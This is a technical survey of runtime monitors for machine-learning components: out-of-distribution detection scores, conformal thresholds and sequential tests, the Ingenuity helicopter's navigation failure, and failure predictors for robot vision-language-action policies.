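This takes memory and search time. Storing 2,048 features for each of 1.2 million training images, at four bytes per feature, takes about 10 gigabytes. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, call such storage infeasible for real vehicles. Engineers can reduce it by keeping only a sample.

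Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores both fail when the network's features don't capture what distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in its features, and the Mahalanobis score did barely better than chance. They also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor has, and it still could not cleanly separate the harder sets.

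Reconstruction error needs an autoencoder, like the one for sensor signals but trained on camera images. For an image x and its reconstruction x̂, the score is ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. The score is useful only if the autoencoder rebuilds familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. However, a plain white wall is easy to rebuild even if the training set contained none, and dense foliage is hard to rebuild even if the training set included it. The score also weights every pixel equally, so if an unfamiliar wire covers one pixel in a thousand, the autoencoder can get it completely wrong while hardly changing the total.

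### Benchmark results

To compare scores, researchers take a classifier trained on one collection of images and test it on familiar images mixed with images from other classes. They usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar image is scored as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. "Near" test sets contain images that are hard to tell from the familiar ones, and "far" sets contain easier ones. The table shows results from *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs.

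| Score (AUROC, %) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

These figures are now history, but one pattern in them has lasted. No method won everywhere. Nearest neighbours came first on CIFAR-10 and fell behind the plain softmax score on ImageNet's near sets. (The comparison left out methods based on generative models, which Zhang and colleagues considered generally less competitive and unproven on data as large as ImageNet.)

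The Mahalanobis score was by far the worst of the four on ImageNet, but *Mahalanobis++* (2025) improved it by rescaling every feature vector to length one before fitting the clouds. Feature vectors can differ in length for reasons that have little to do with what the image shows, and these differences fit poorly with the assumption that the clouds share a bell shape. With this small change, the score consistently beat nearest neighbours across many ImageNet models.

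A more accurate classifier does not necessarily have a better monitor. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 detection scores to 56 networks with the same architecture and training set but different training procedures. Average detection improved with accuracy up to the ordinary baseline of about 76%, then declined slightly, and some scores lost much more than others. Some of the procedures that raise accuracy bring the features closer together, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. A team that upgrades the drone's detector should therefore test the monitor again, even if the new detector makes fewer mistakes.

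Features from large models trained on much broader data help detect unfamiliar inputs, presumably because these models had to learn more distinctions than a single list of classes requires. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, surpassed earlier approaches without any tuning. Tuning the model on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four test sets.

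Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) present the hardest current test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They searched ImageNet's validation images for labelling mistakes, such as a Denison barb (an aquarium fish) labelled "electric ray". Of 2,597 doubtful images, they confirmed that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes. They set the monitor's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then counted how many of the 655 it also accepted. The best conventional classifier, built on a seven-billion-parameter model and using a variant of the rescaled Mahalanobis score, accepted 64.4%, and no combination in the study accepted less than 51%.

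This is close to a worst case, since people had already mistaken every one of these images for a familiar class. Similar technology does much better on easier sets. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model that matches images with words, reports an AUROC of 96.7% on close-ups of textures and 84.2% on NINCO, a hand-checked set of unfamiliar objects. Progress on easy sets doesn't always carry over to harder ones. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a score based on the centres of the classes improved detection most on textures but consistently worsened it on a set of classes chosen to resemble ImageNet's. Sets that resemble the training data are probably the better guide for the drone, because it is more likely to meet a strange kind of wire against an ordinary sky than a close-up of knitted wool.

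A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images is also far too strict for flight. At ten images a second, rejecting the other 5% means a false alarm every two seconds on average.

### Setting the threshold with conformal p-values

Conformal prediction offers a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Engineers set aside n familiar images that played no part in training and compute the score of each. These are the calibration scores. (Training images won't do, because the network has already adapted to them and their scores tend to be too low.) For a new image, the monitor computes

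p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

A small p means that few calibration images looked as strange as the new one. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image was equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the probability that p is at most α is itself at most α.

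With n = 999 and an alarm whenever p is 0.01 or less, the alarm sounds only if at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. The new score is then among the ten highest of 1,000. For a familiar image, the chance of this is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This argument works for any score and doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

At ten frames a second, though, 1% per frame can still mean 360 alarms an hour. Lowering the limit requires more data, because p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 999 calibration images, the strictest limit is 0.001, and a limit of one in a million would require at least 999,999 images. The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have drawn. For any particular set of 999, the true rate is typically within about 0.3 percentage points of 1%.

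The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that ignored the image and gave it a random score would still satisfy the guarantee, but it could not tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The number of unfamiliar images a monitor catches depends on its score, and benchmarks are still the main evidence of how well a score detects them.

### Combining evidence over time

A single odd frame matters less than a run of them, so monitors combine p-values across frames. One method treats each frame as a bet against the claim that the images resemble the training data. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and at every frame multiplies it by ε·p^(ε−1), where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

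If the images are familiar and the p-values are independent, the factor averages at most 1, so the bet is never favourable. Such a process is called a martingale, or strictly a supermartingale if the average can fall below 1. By Ville's inequality, the capital then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. This limit applies to the whole flight rather than to each frame, which is far better than 360 alarms an hour. Three frames in a row with p = 0.01 are enough to raise the capital to 125.

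The capital shrinks during normal operation, which delays detection when an unfamiliar input arrives. On familiar images, its logarithm falls by an average of 0.19 per frame. After 100 seconds of normal flight, the monitor would need about 12 seconds of frames at p = 0.01 to bring the capital back to 1. Cai and Koutsoukos avoid this by computing the capital afresh for each frame or over a short sliding window. In one of their two detectors, they then feed its logarithm into a cumulative sum that cannot fall below zero.

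A more serious problem is that successive frames, like residuals during a gust, are not independent, because each image is nearly a copy of the last. Suppose the drone passes a harmless advertising balloon, and only one familiar image in a hundred looks as unusual. The balloon stays in view for three seconds, and all thirty frames have a p-value near 0.01. The capital grows by a factor of 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, as if the drone had seen thirty independent unusual images, when it has seen only one slightly unusual object. With dependent frames like these, Ville's inequality no longer applies, and the real false-alarm rate can be far above 1%.

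Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge the problem for their sliding window. Their other detector processes one frame at a time. An autoencoder with a random element produces several reconstructions of the frame, and each yields a p-value. They argue that these p-values are independent, but that seems doubtful, because if a familiar image is hard to reconstruct, all its reconstructions will be poor. In one of their test drives, a speed-limit sign had this effect, and the p-values dropped until the car had passed it.

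Their experiment still gives an idea of what such monitors can do. In a driving simulator, a network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and an automatic brake relied on the estimate. The training images had rain levels of up to 20 on a scale of 100, and the rain rose above that in 92 of 200 test drives. In one of these, the estimate was eventually wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The monitors detected all 92 cases and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108 drives. Their average delay was 0.6 to 1.04 seconds, and a car travelling at 95 kilometres an hour covers 26 metres in one second.

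The false-alarm counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Each drive lasted about seven seconds, so 108 drives total less than 13 minutes, and zero false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the thresholds by searching for settings with a short delay, and they don't mention using a separate set of drives for that search.

Engineers can restore the guarantee by calibrating on whole flights. They record 99 ordinary flights and keep only the highest score from each. If the monitor raises an alarm when any score in a new flight exceeds all 99, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1% per flight, however strongly the frames within a flight resemble each other. The flights must still be exchangeable, so 99 flights recorded in July don't guarantee this rate for a flight in December.

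### When unfamiliar images look likely

A generative model learns the distribution p(x) of the training images, so a monitor could reject any image to which the model gives a low likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea by training a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of images of things like dogs, horses and trucks, and then giving it photographs of house numbers.

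Likelihood is given here in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New images from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389, so the model assigned a higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images. With 3,072 values per image, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model produced the same result. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

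The likelihood of a single image can be a poor guide to whether it is typical. If each of the 3,072 values varied independently around mid-grey, following a normal distribution, the most likely image would be uniform grey, but a random draw would almost never look like that. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the effect, for a restricted type of model that they could analyse, by the means and variances of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model. House numbers vary less than pictures of animals, so they lie closer to the centre, where likelihood is highest. A monitor could also raise an alarm when likelihood is unusually high, but it would still miss unfamiliar images with ordinary likelihoods.

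Another response is to divide the likelihood by that of a second model, trained on distorted copies of the images, to cancel the influence of smooth backgrounds. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested several versions of this ratio on the same pair of datasets. With blurred copies, it reached an AUROC of 94.7% on ordinary house numbers, largely solving the original example. When the house numbers were 1.8 times as bright, the AUROC fell to 31.2%, well below chance. Other distortions either worked better on the brightened images or failed even on the ordinary ones, and a developer who has never seen the unfamiliar images has little basis for choosing a distortion.

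### What theory allows

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) develops results first published in 2022 on whether an algorithm can learn out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning framework, in which a task is learnable if an algorithm with enough data almost always gets close to the lowest achievable error. The paper proves that under several sets of conditions, no algorithm can do this for OOD detection.

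Suppose a familiar cable and an unfamiliar crane wire look identical in fog. Whether it is better to raise an alarm depends on how often each occurs. The training data contain no information about cranes, and adding more images of cables would not provide it.

Fang and colleagues themselves note that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, question the standard of success. Under the strict definition of learnability, a single amount of data must be enough for every possible distribution. If the required amount may depend on the distribution, several of the negative results become positive. This is encouraging, but of limited help to someone who has to certify the drone, because nobody knows in advance which distribution it will meet, so nobody knows how many images are enough.

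### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should catch wrong outputs. They define a model's scope as the inputs on which it is correct and call all other inputs out-of-model-scope. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs might therefore be the wrong tool, because it would flag unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly and miss familiar ones that it gets wrong.

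Their main experiment simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy with test data because the researchers know where each image comes from. They counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch across 27 test sets and two network designs. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, so that every answer on them was wrong, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. The remaining errors were on familiar images. The detector missed a larger share of errors when the unfamiliar images had altered brightness, blur or deliberate tampering.

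The figure for new classes could be much worse in service, since it depends on how common unfamiliar images are. If a classifier is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images, a perfect OOD detector catches about 94% of its errors in a test with equal numbers of familiar and new-class images, but only about 14% when one image in a hundred is from a new class.

The same detector would also reject correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images by a moderate amount, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. Real detection scores lead to this kind of mistake too. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and resampled pictures of familiar classes to the familiar side of their test, the AUROC of most methods on ImageNet's near sets fell by more than ten points.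 Cai and Koutsoukos tested a monitor on a self-driving car, using lines painted on the road as an attack to mislead the car. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69.

Guérin and colleagues agree that the argument is more about how to judge monitors than how to build them. They recommend using the same scores but testing whether they catch the network's errors, which changes which monitor looks best. This approach also suggests leaving out images that the network gets wrong when training the monitor, since they are poor examples of safe inputs. For one simple monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no extra false alarms.

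A second reply, which seems stronger, is that counting errors requires examples of them. A developer can measure how often the detector fails in rain only if someone has collected and labelled rainy images. If nobody has recorded a condition, the developer can't measure an error rate for it, and the unfamiliarity of the input is the only warning available. On this view, the drone should have an estimate of likely error for conditions its makers have tested and an OOD score for the rest.

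Recent work on aircraft that land by camera has moved in this direction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the distinction and treats OOD detection as at best a rough substitute for detecting errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal features include the meaningful ones its final stage relies on, and discarding the output if they are absent. This could catch cases where an image passes every check on its pixels and the network returns a confident position, but nothing inside the network indicates that it found the runway. The paper also uses the name "out-of-model-scope" for this test, but the test examines how the network reached its answer, so an output that passes can still be wrong.

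### Ingenuity's last flight

Unfamiliar inputs can also cause handwritten software to fail. Ingenuity, NASA's small Mars helicopter, estimated its motion by using a downward-facing camera to track features on the ground, such as rocks and ridges. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the designers had assumed flat ground with plenty of pebbles. That assumption was more than adequate for the five planned test flights, but the helicopter made 72 flights over almost three years, and by the end it was in a region of steep sand ripples with few features.

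The last flight, on January 18, 2024, was a short vertical hop. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began its descent after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact. The investigators think it most likely that errors in the estimated velocity led it to touch down while moving quickly sideways, and that it then struck the slope of a ripple, tilted sharply, and snapped all four rotor blades. They had no eyewitness or flight recorder, and other explanations remain possible. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, told a briefing reported by SpaceNews that the root cause was "degraded navigation due to visually bland terrain", perhaps combined with steep slopes.

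This can happen even if the camera and the tracking program are working correctly. As with Ariane 5, the software received inputs outside the conditions it was designed for. The problem was easier than the drone's in one respect, because the designers could state their assumption in words. A count of tracked features would have served as an OOD score without a Mahalanobis distance, and the flight data show that there were too few features to track.

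An alarm at that moment would have come very late, because the helicopter was already descending and needed its camera to estimate its velocity for landing. There had been an earlier warning on flight 70, on December 22, 2023. NASA's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* records that the helicopter crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had ever flown over, had trouble tracking the surface and landed roughly.

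## Predicting that a learned robot policy will fail

A count of tracked features would have shown that Ingenuity could no longer track the ground with its camera, but not whether the landing would fail. An operator deciding whether to interrupt a robot needs a prediction of whether it will complete its task.

Predicting failure matters most when a learned component chooses the robot's movements. A policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the policy is a large neural network that takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction such as "put all red blocks in the top drawer", and returns movement commands. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The studies below use real or simulated robot arms, but a drone that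 used a learned policy to land would have the same problem.

A single command from such a policy is rarely right or wrong by itself, because an arm that misses a cup can reach for it again. Researchers therefore label whole runs, usually counting a run as a success if the robot completes the task before a time limit and as a failure otherwise. An input's unfamiliarity is an imperfect predictor of failed runs, as it is of a classifier's errors. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-FAIL* that inconsistent plans can make a policy fail even in a scene that looks normal.

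### Plans that contradict each other

VLAs usually plan several movements at once. Suppose a policy plans 20 movements, the robot carries out the first 10, and the policy then makes a new plan from new images. The last 10 movements of the old plan and the first 10 of the new one cover the same period. They nearly match in a good run, but in a failing run the old plan may move the gripper left where the new one moves it right.

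Sentinel, a monitor from 2024, was an early attempt to use this. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes its two parts. One part, STAC, draws many possible plans at each step and measures how much their distribution has changed since the previous step, over the movements that both sets of plans cover. But a stuck robot can have consistent plans, so the other part gives video of the run to a vision-language model and asks whether the task is progressing. Neither part needs recordings of failures. Agia tested Sentinel on tasks such as closing a box in simulation and tucking in a chair with a real robot.

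Later teams have run STAC on VLAs as a comparison for their own methods, with very uneven results. In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.477 on 600 simulated runs, no better than guessing. Seligmann and colleagues tested STAC on a real arm with a policy called X-VLA, where it caught every failure in a cup-stacking task and none in five other tasks. These results may partly reflect a poor fit, because Agia developed STAC for a different kind of policy. STAC also takes a lot of computation. Seligmann and colleagues drew 32 plans at every step and had to run it on recordings afterwards because it could not keep up with the robot.

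Their own version needs only the plans that the policy makes anyway:

1. For each of the three directions in space, it takes the average gap between the gripper positions in the old and new plans.
2. It divides this gap by the distance that the new plan covers in that direction, because a given gap matters more during a slow, precise movement.
3. It averages the three results to get c(t).
4. It smooths them over time with S(t) = 0.9 S(t−1) + 0.1 c(t).

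A gap of 2 centimetres counts as 0.2 in a movement of 10 centimetres and as 0.5 in a movement of 4 centimetres. S is smoothed because a robot sometimes has good reason to change its plan. Starting from zero, a single value of 0.5 raises S to only 0.05, but ten in a row raise it to 0.33, so the alarm comes later than it would without smoothing.

### Progress and risk inside the policy

A policy computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, to turn an image into a command. A probe is a small model that predicts something from those activations. Running the probe takes very little extra computation, because the policy has already computed them.

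Bhardwaj and colleagues use a probe to estimate progress. They label each moment t of a successful demonstration of length T with the share of the task remaining, 1 − t/T, and fit a linear function that predicts this share from the activations. During operation, the monitor compares the prediction with what the clock suggests:

s(t) = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs last 20 seconds on average, a quarter of the task should remain after 15. A probe that reads 0.60 at that point gives a score of 0.35, meaning that the robot is well behind.

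They trained the probe on 300 successful simulated runs of six tasks with the policy π0.5, and tested it on 600 others, half of them failures. They report an AUROC of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on six real tasks, which they say matches or exceeds other monitors. One of those monitors scores 0.930 elsewhere in their paper, so the figures presumably come from different tests. The probe ran 5 to 20,000 times faster than monitors that use a separate large model.

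This score depends partly on elapsed time. After 30 seconds in the example, the expected share remaining is −0.5, so a robot that has almost finished still gets a score of about 0.5. This penalises slow successes. It can also make a monitor look better in testing than it is. If researchers stop each successful run at the moment of success but let failed runs continue to the time limit, run length alone can be enough to distinguish them. Seligmann and colleagues avoid this by letting every run continue to the limit.

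SAFE, published in 2025, trains its probe on failures as well. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), who build on SAFE in *SAFECAST*, describe the probe as a small network that takes the activations just before the policy's final layer and returns a risk score at each moment. It is trained on runs labelled as successes or failures to predict the final outcome from every moment of the run. In the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the simpler version of SAFE took 0.12 milliseconds per prediction.

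SAFE's training labels every moment of a failed run "failure", which is crude. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that a robot may pick up a carrot perfectly and then drop it beside the bowl, yet the grasp is still treated as part of the failure. They require only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one by some margin, and that scores after the sharpest rise be higher on average than scores before it. The network can then learn to find when a run goes wrong without anyone marking the moment. They report up to 11.7% better accuracy than the best earlier classifier, across tests that included a real robot arm.

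All of these probes assess the current situation. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to assess the next action before the robot takes it. They first train a detector that compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers and computes a risk score from the list. A second network uses this list and the proposed movements to predict what the list will be after the robot moves, and the same detector scores the predicted list. An alarm sounds if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

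The benefit depended on the policy in simulated tests on ten household-style tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. Alarm time is a fraction of the run, with a missed failure counted as 1.

| Monitor | OpenVLA, accuracy | OpenVLA, alarm time | π0, accuracy | π0, alarm time |
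|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.687 | 0.64 | 0.869 | 0.38 |
| ReAP, present risk only | 0.744 | 0.45 | 0.838 | 0.47 |
| ReAP, present and predicted risk | 0.770 | 0.33 | 0.865 | 0.40 |

With OpenVLA, ReAP was more accurate than SAFE and raised the alarm in about half the time. With π0, it was no better on either measure. Alarm time means little by itself. Another monitor in the same comparison had the earliest alarms with π0, at 0.16, but its balanced accuracy was 0.531, close to chance, so it mostly raised early alarms whether or not the policy was going to fail.

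### Distance from successful behaviour

FAIL-Detect, also from 2025, is trained only on successful runs. Its best version uses a generative model trained to turn random noise into the features of those runs. Applying the model in reverse turns features back into noise, and the size of that noise is the failure score. Unusual features produce larger noise than features like those in the training data.

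Seligmann and colleagues return to the simpler Mahalanobis distance, with two changes for robots. Many VLAs produce a plan by refining random noise, so the same image can give different features each time. The monitor therefore computes its features from one fixed noise sample. It also keeps a separate mean and covariance for each position in the plan, since predicting the tenth movement probably takes different features from predicting the first. The score is the largest distance over all positions. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either this score or the disagreement between plans exceeds its threshold.

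Their tests on a real arm covered six tasks and two policies, X-VLA and the larger π0.5, with between 62 and 235 runs for each combination. Some runs had objects in unfamiliar positions or colours, but the task was always possible. The researchers set each threshold using 20 successful runs, aiming for false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

| Task | X-VLA, failures caught | X-VLA, false alarms | π0.5, failures caught | π0.5, false alarms |
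|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Put red blocks in a drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Stack cups | 96% | 8% | – | – |
| Toy kitchen, several steps | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack two T-shapes | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Put a cup in a toy mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

(The table omits cups for π0.5 because the paper prints identical figures for both policies, which looks like a slip.)

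The two signals catch different failures. For π0.5, feature distance alone caught 3% of the failures with blocks, and disagreement between plans caught 82%. For X-VLA with the drawer, distance caught 96% and disagreement caught 40%. Disagreement tends to detect a robot that moves jerkily, because its plans are inconsistent, while feature distance detects one that repeats the same useless movement. Both signals can miss a robot that stops or ignores its instruction while its plans stay consistent.

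Some of the false-alarm rates are based on very few runs. X-VLA stacked the T-shapes successfully in about 22 runs, and 20 of those were used for calibration, so its 0% comes from about two runs. Its 17% for the mixer is probably one run in six. The 33% for π0.5 and the drawer is harder to dismiss, because it had about 67 successful runs. Two detectors set to 5% each can reach 10% together, and chance can raise the rate further when the calibration set is small. If the threshold is the highest of 20 calibration scores, a detector set to 5% will have a true false-alarm rate above 14% about one time in twenty. Even so, 33% would require unusually bad luck, especially as the calibration runs came from the same pool as the test runs.

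Warning time also varied, with the first alarm coming on average between about 30% and 70% of the way through a failed run. These averages cover many possible thresholds and count a missed failure as detected at the end of the run. Each percentage is the area under the paper's detection-time curve divided by the policy's success rate, which is the width of the range that the curve covers. The monitor added 3 milliseconds to the 136 that X-VLA takes to produce a plan, and 1 millisecond to the 77 that π0.5 takes. It also needed about an hour of preparation for each policy.

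Seligmann and colleagues also ran about 9,600 simulated trials for each policy on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions. VLA-FAIL caught between 74% and 99% of failures across its four task groups. In one group, only about 11% of π0.5's successful runs triggered an alarm, but more than half of the alarms were false because the policy succeeded 88% of the time. This is a milder form of the effect seen with the drone's rare hardware faults.

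### Movements that don't match the images

A robot can roughly predict how its movements should change the camera image. If the arm moves left and the image stays still, something is wrong, even if the image looks ordinary and the plan is smooth. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) base the monitor in *ActFovea* on this idea.

The monitor uses the joint angles and a camera model to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image and which way it should move next. It then finds the gripper in the actual image and checks its position, direction and distance moved against what was expected. It also checks whether the image is late or repeats an earlier one. An unchanged image may be normal if the robot has paused, but not if the joints have turned. The monitor combines these checks into one risk score and uses the pattern of disagreement to identify the likely type of disturbance.

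Yu and colleagues tested a system that tries to detect problems and correct them. They ran the policy π0 on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, deliberately disturbed the runs, and measured how many tasks the robot finished with and without the system.

| Disturbance | Success without ActFovea | Success with ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern pasted over part of the image | 49.3% | 90.3% |
| Late images | 76.2% | 86.0% |
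| Planned movements drift off course | 83.1% | 90.1% |

When the camera kept repeating an old frame, the system stopped the robot safely in every trial. Without any disturbance, success stayed at about 93%, so unnecessary interventions did little harm.

The large gain in the first row needs some caution. The researchers blended a fixed pattern into the images after a clean start, and the repair step assumes exactly this kind of blending when it subtracts the pattern. A muddy splash on the lens would be harder to remove. The comparison also can't detect a robot that puts the wrong cup in the mixer, because its images and movements still agree. The comparison might still be quite useful for the drone, since a frozen camera in flight is dangerous and the inertial sensor records movement independently.

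### Thresholds that change during the task

A risk score often rises and falls over a normal run. Suppose that, in successful runs, a score averages 0.2 while the arm approaches an object and 0.6 while it grasps. A constant threshold has to lie above 0.6 to avoid constant false alarms, so it would ignore a score of 0.5 during the approach, which is highly unusual. SAFE and several later monitors therefore let the threshold follow the normal course of the task, using a version of conformal prediction for whole curves. In its simplest form:

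1. Engineers average the scores of one set of successful runs at each moment t, which gives a curve μ(t).
2. For every run in a second set of successful runs, they find the largest amount by which its score ever rises above μ(t).
3. They choose a margin q that at most a fraction α of new successful runs should exceed. With 19 runs in the second set and α = 0.05, q is the largest of the 19 amounts.
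4. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds μ(t) + q.

If q is 0.15, the threshold is 0.35 during the approach and 0.75 during the grasp, so a score of 0.5 during the approach sets off the alarm. Because each calibration run contributes only its worst moment, the 5% limit applies to the whole run, as it does with calibration on whole flights.

A threshold that varies with time works only if a given time corresponds to the same stage of the task in every run. In the drawer task, the robot had to put away one to three blocks, so after ten seconds one run might be nearly over and another just starting. Seligmann and colleagues therefore used a constant threshold. Liu and colleagues tried replacing clock time with the fraction of the run completed, or with a few broad stages. Both options require some estimate of how long an unfinished run will last.

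### When the calibration runs are too familiar

As before, the guarantee holds only if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. The monitor is meant to catch trouble in unfamiliar conditions, which can violate this assumption. Suppose engineers calibrate it in a tidy laboratory and the robot then works in a cluttered kitchen. The clutter may raise the score even when the robot succeeds, causing false alarms. It may also change the activations so that failing runs get low scores, and the guarantee doesn't cover missed failures even when the runs are exchangeable.

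Rajaprakash and colleagues take ordinary tasks and change something that shouldn't matter, for example by adding a toy to the table, changing the background or rewording the instruction. Then they run the policy again and record whether it succeeds. They use these extra runs, which they call contrast sets, both to train a SAFE-style probe and to calibrate its threshold.

They tested this in simulation with π0 and OpenVLA, and on a real arm with π0 and a variant called π0-FAST, under stronger changes such as new objects, new tasks and different lighting. Data from the real arm were scarce. For π0, the probe was trained on 44 ordinary and 32 contrast runs and calibrated on 42 and 30 more. The table shows F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

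| F1 | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings. But on the real arm with π0, its F1 was lower than that of a rule that calls every run a failure. Such a rule gets a high F1 when failures are common, and its score here implies that about 58% of the runs failed. The rule would be useless in practice because it would also stop every run that was going well. Still, a monitor that scores this far below it is missing many failures.

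It is also hard to choose an operating point from the averages, because each is a mean over nine thresholds, with permitted false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, and nobody would choose most of those. The paper's other measure, the area under a curve of detections against false alarms, shows larger gains, from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on the real arm. A rule that always predicts failure scores zero on this measure but would score 0.5 on an ordinary AUROC, so the measure can be used to compare SAFECAST with SAFE but not with figures from other papers.

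It is unclear whether better calibration was the main reason for the improvement. For π0 on the real arm, adding contrast runs only to the probe's training raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.58, higher than with the full method. Adding them only to the calibration raised it to 0.45. The probe seems to have benefited more from seeing varied examples than from a better threshold, but the other measure favoured calibration for the same policy.

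Rajaprakash and colleagues don't claim to have restored the conformal guarantee, and they expect performance to drop when conditions differ from anything in the contrast sets. Engineers therefore have to guess which changes the robot will meet. This is probably the best available option, and many changes are easy to guess, such as clutter in a kitchen or rain during a drone delivery. The method helps less with changes nobody thought of, such as a tower crane.

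### With and without examples of failure

SAFE, SAFECAST, ReAP and Hide-and-Seek all need failed runs, while Sentinel, FAIL-Detect, VLA-FAIL and Progress Probes need only successful ones. Failed runs are hard to collect and can damage the robot. But a monitor built from only successful runs has to count every departure from them as a possible failure, including harmless ones.

In a fairly direct comparison, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained monitors on all six of their simulated tasks, then repeated the training on only three tasks and tested on the other three, for all 20 ways of dividing the six. The table gives the AUROC for whole runs.

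| Monitor | What it measures | Needs failures | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Risk from activations | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| FAIL-Detect | Unusual activations | No | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| FAIL-Detect, image version | Unusual images | No | 0.881 | 0.667 |
| ACE | Spread of possible plans | No | 0.793 | 0.843 |

Examples of failure gave monitors only a small advantage on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the performance of monitors based on unfamiliarity fell most of the way to chance, presumably because a new task is unfamiliar whether or not the robot is succeeding. Park and colleagues found the same pattern with OpenVLA in simulation. The balanced accuracy of a Mahalanobis score fell from 0.670 on familiar tasks to 0.513 on new ones.

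But ACE, which samples several possible plans and measures how widely they vary, still worked on new tasks without being trained on failures. So a monitor's performance on new tasks may depend on what it measures rather than on whether it was trained on failures. Wide variation between plans looks much the same in any task, while a measure of how far an input is from the training data depends on which data were used. However, ACE needs many sampled plans, and Seligmann and colleagues found it too slow to run while the robot is operating.

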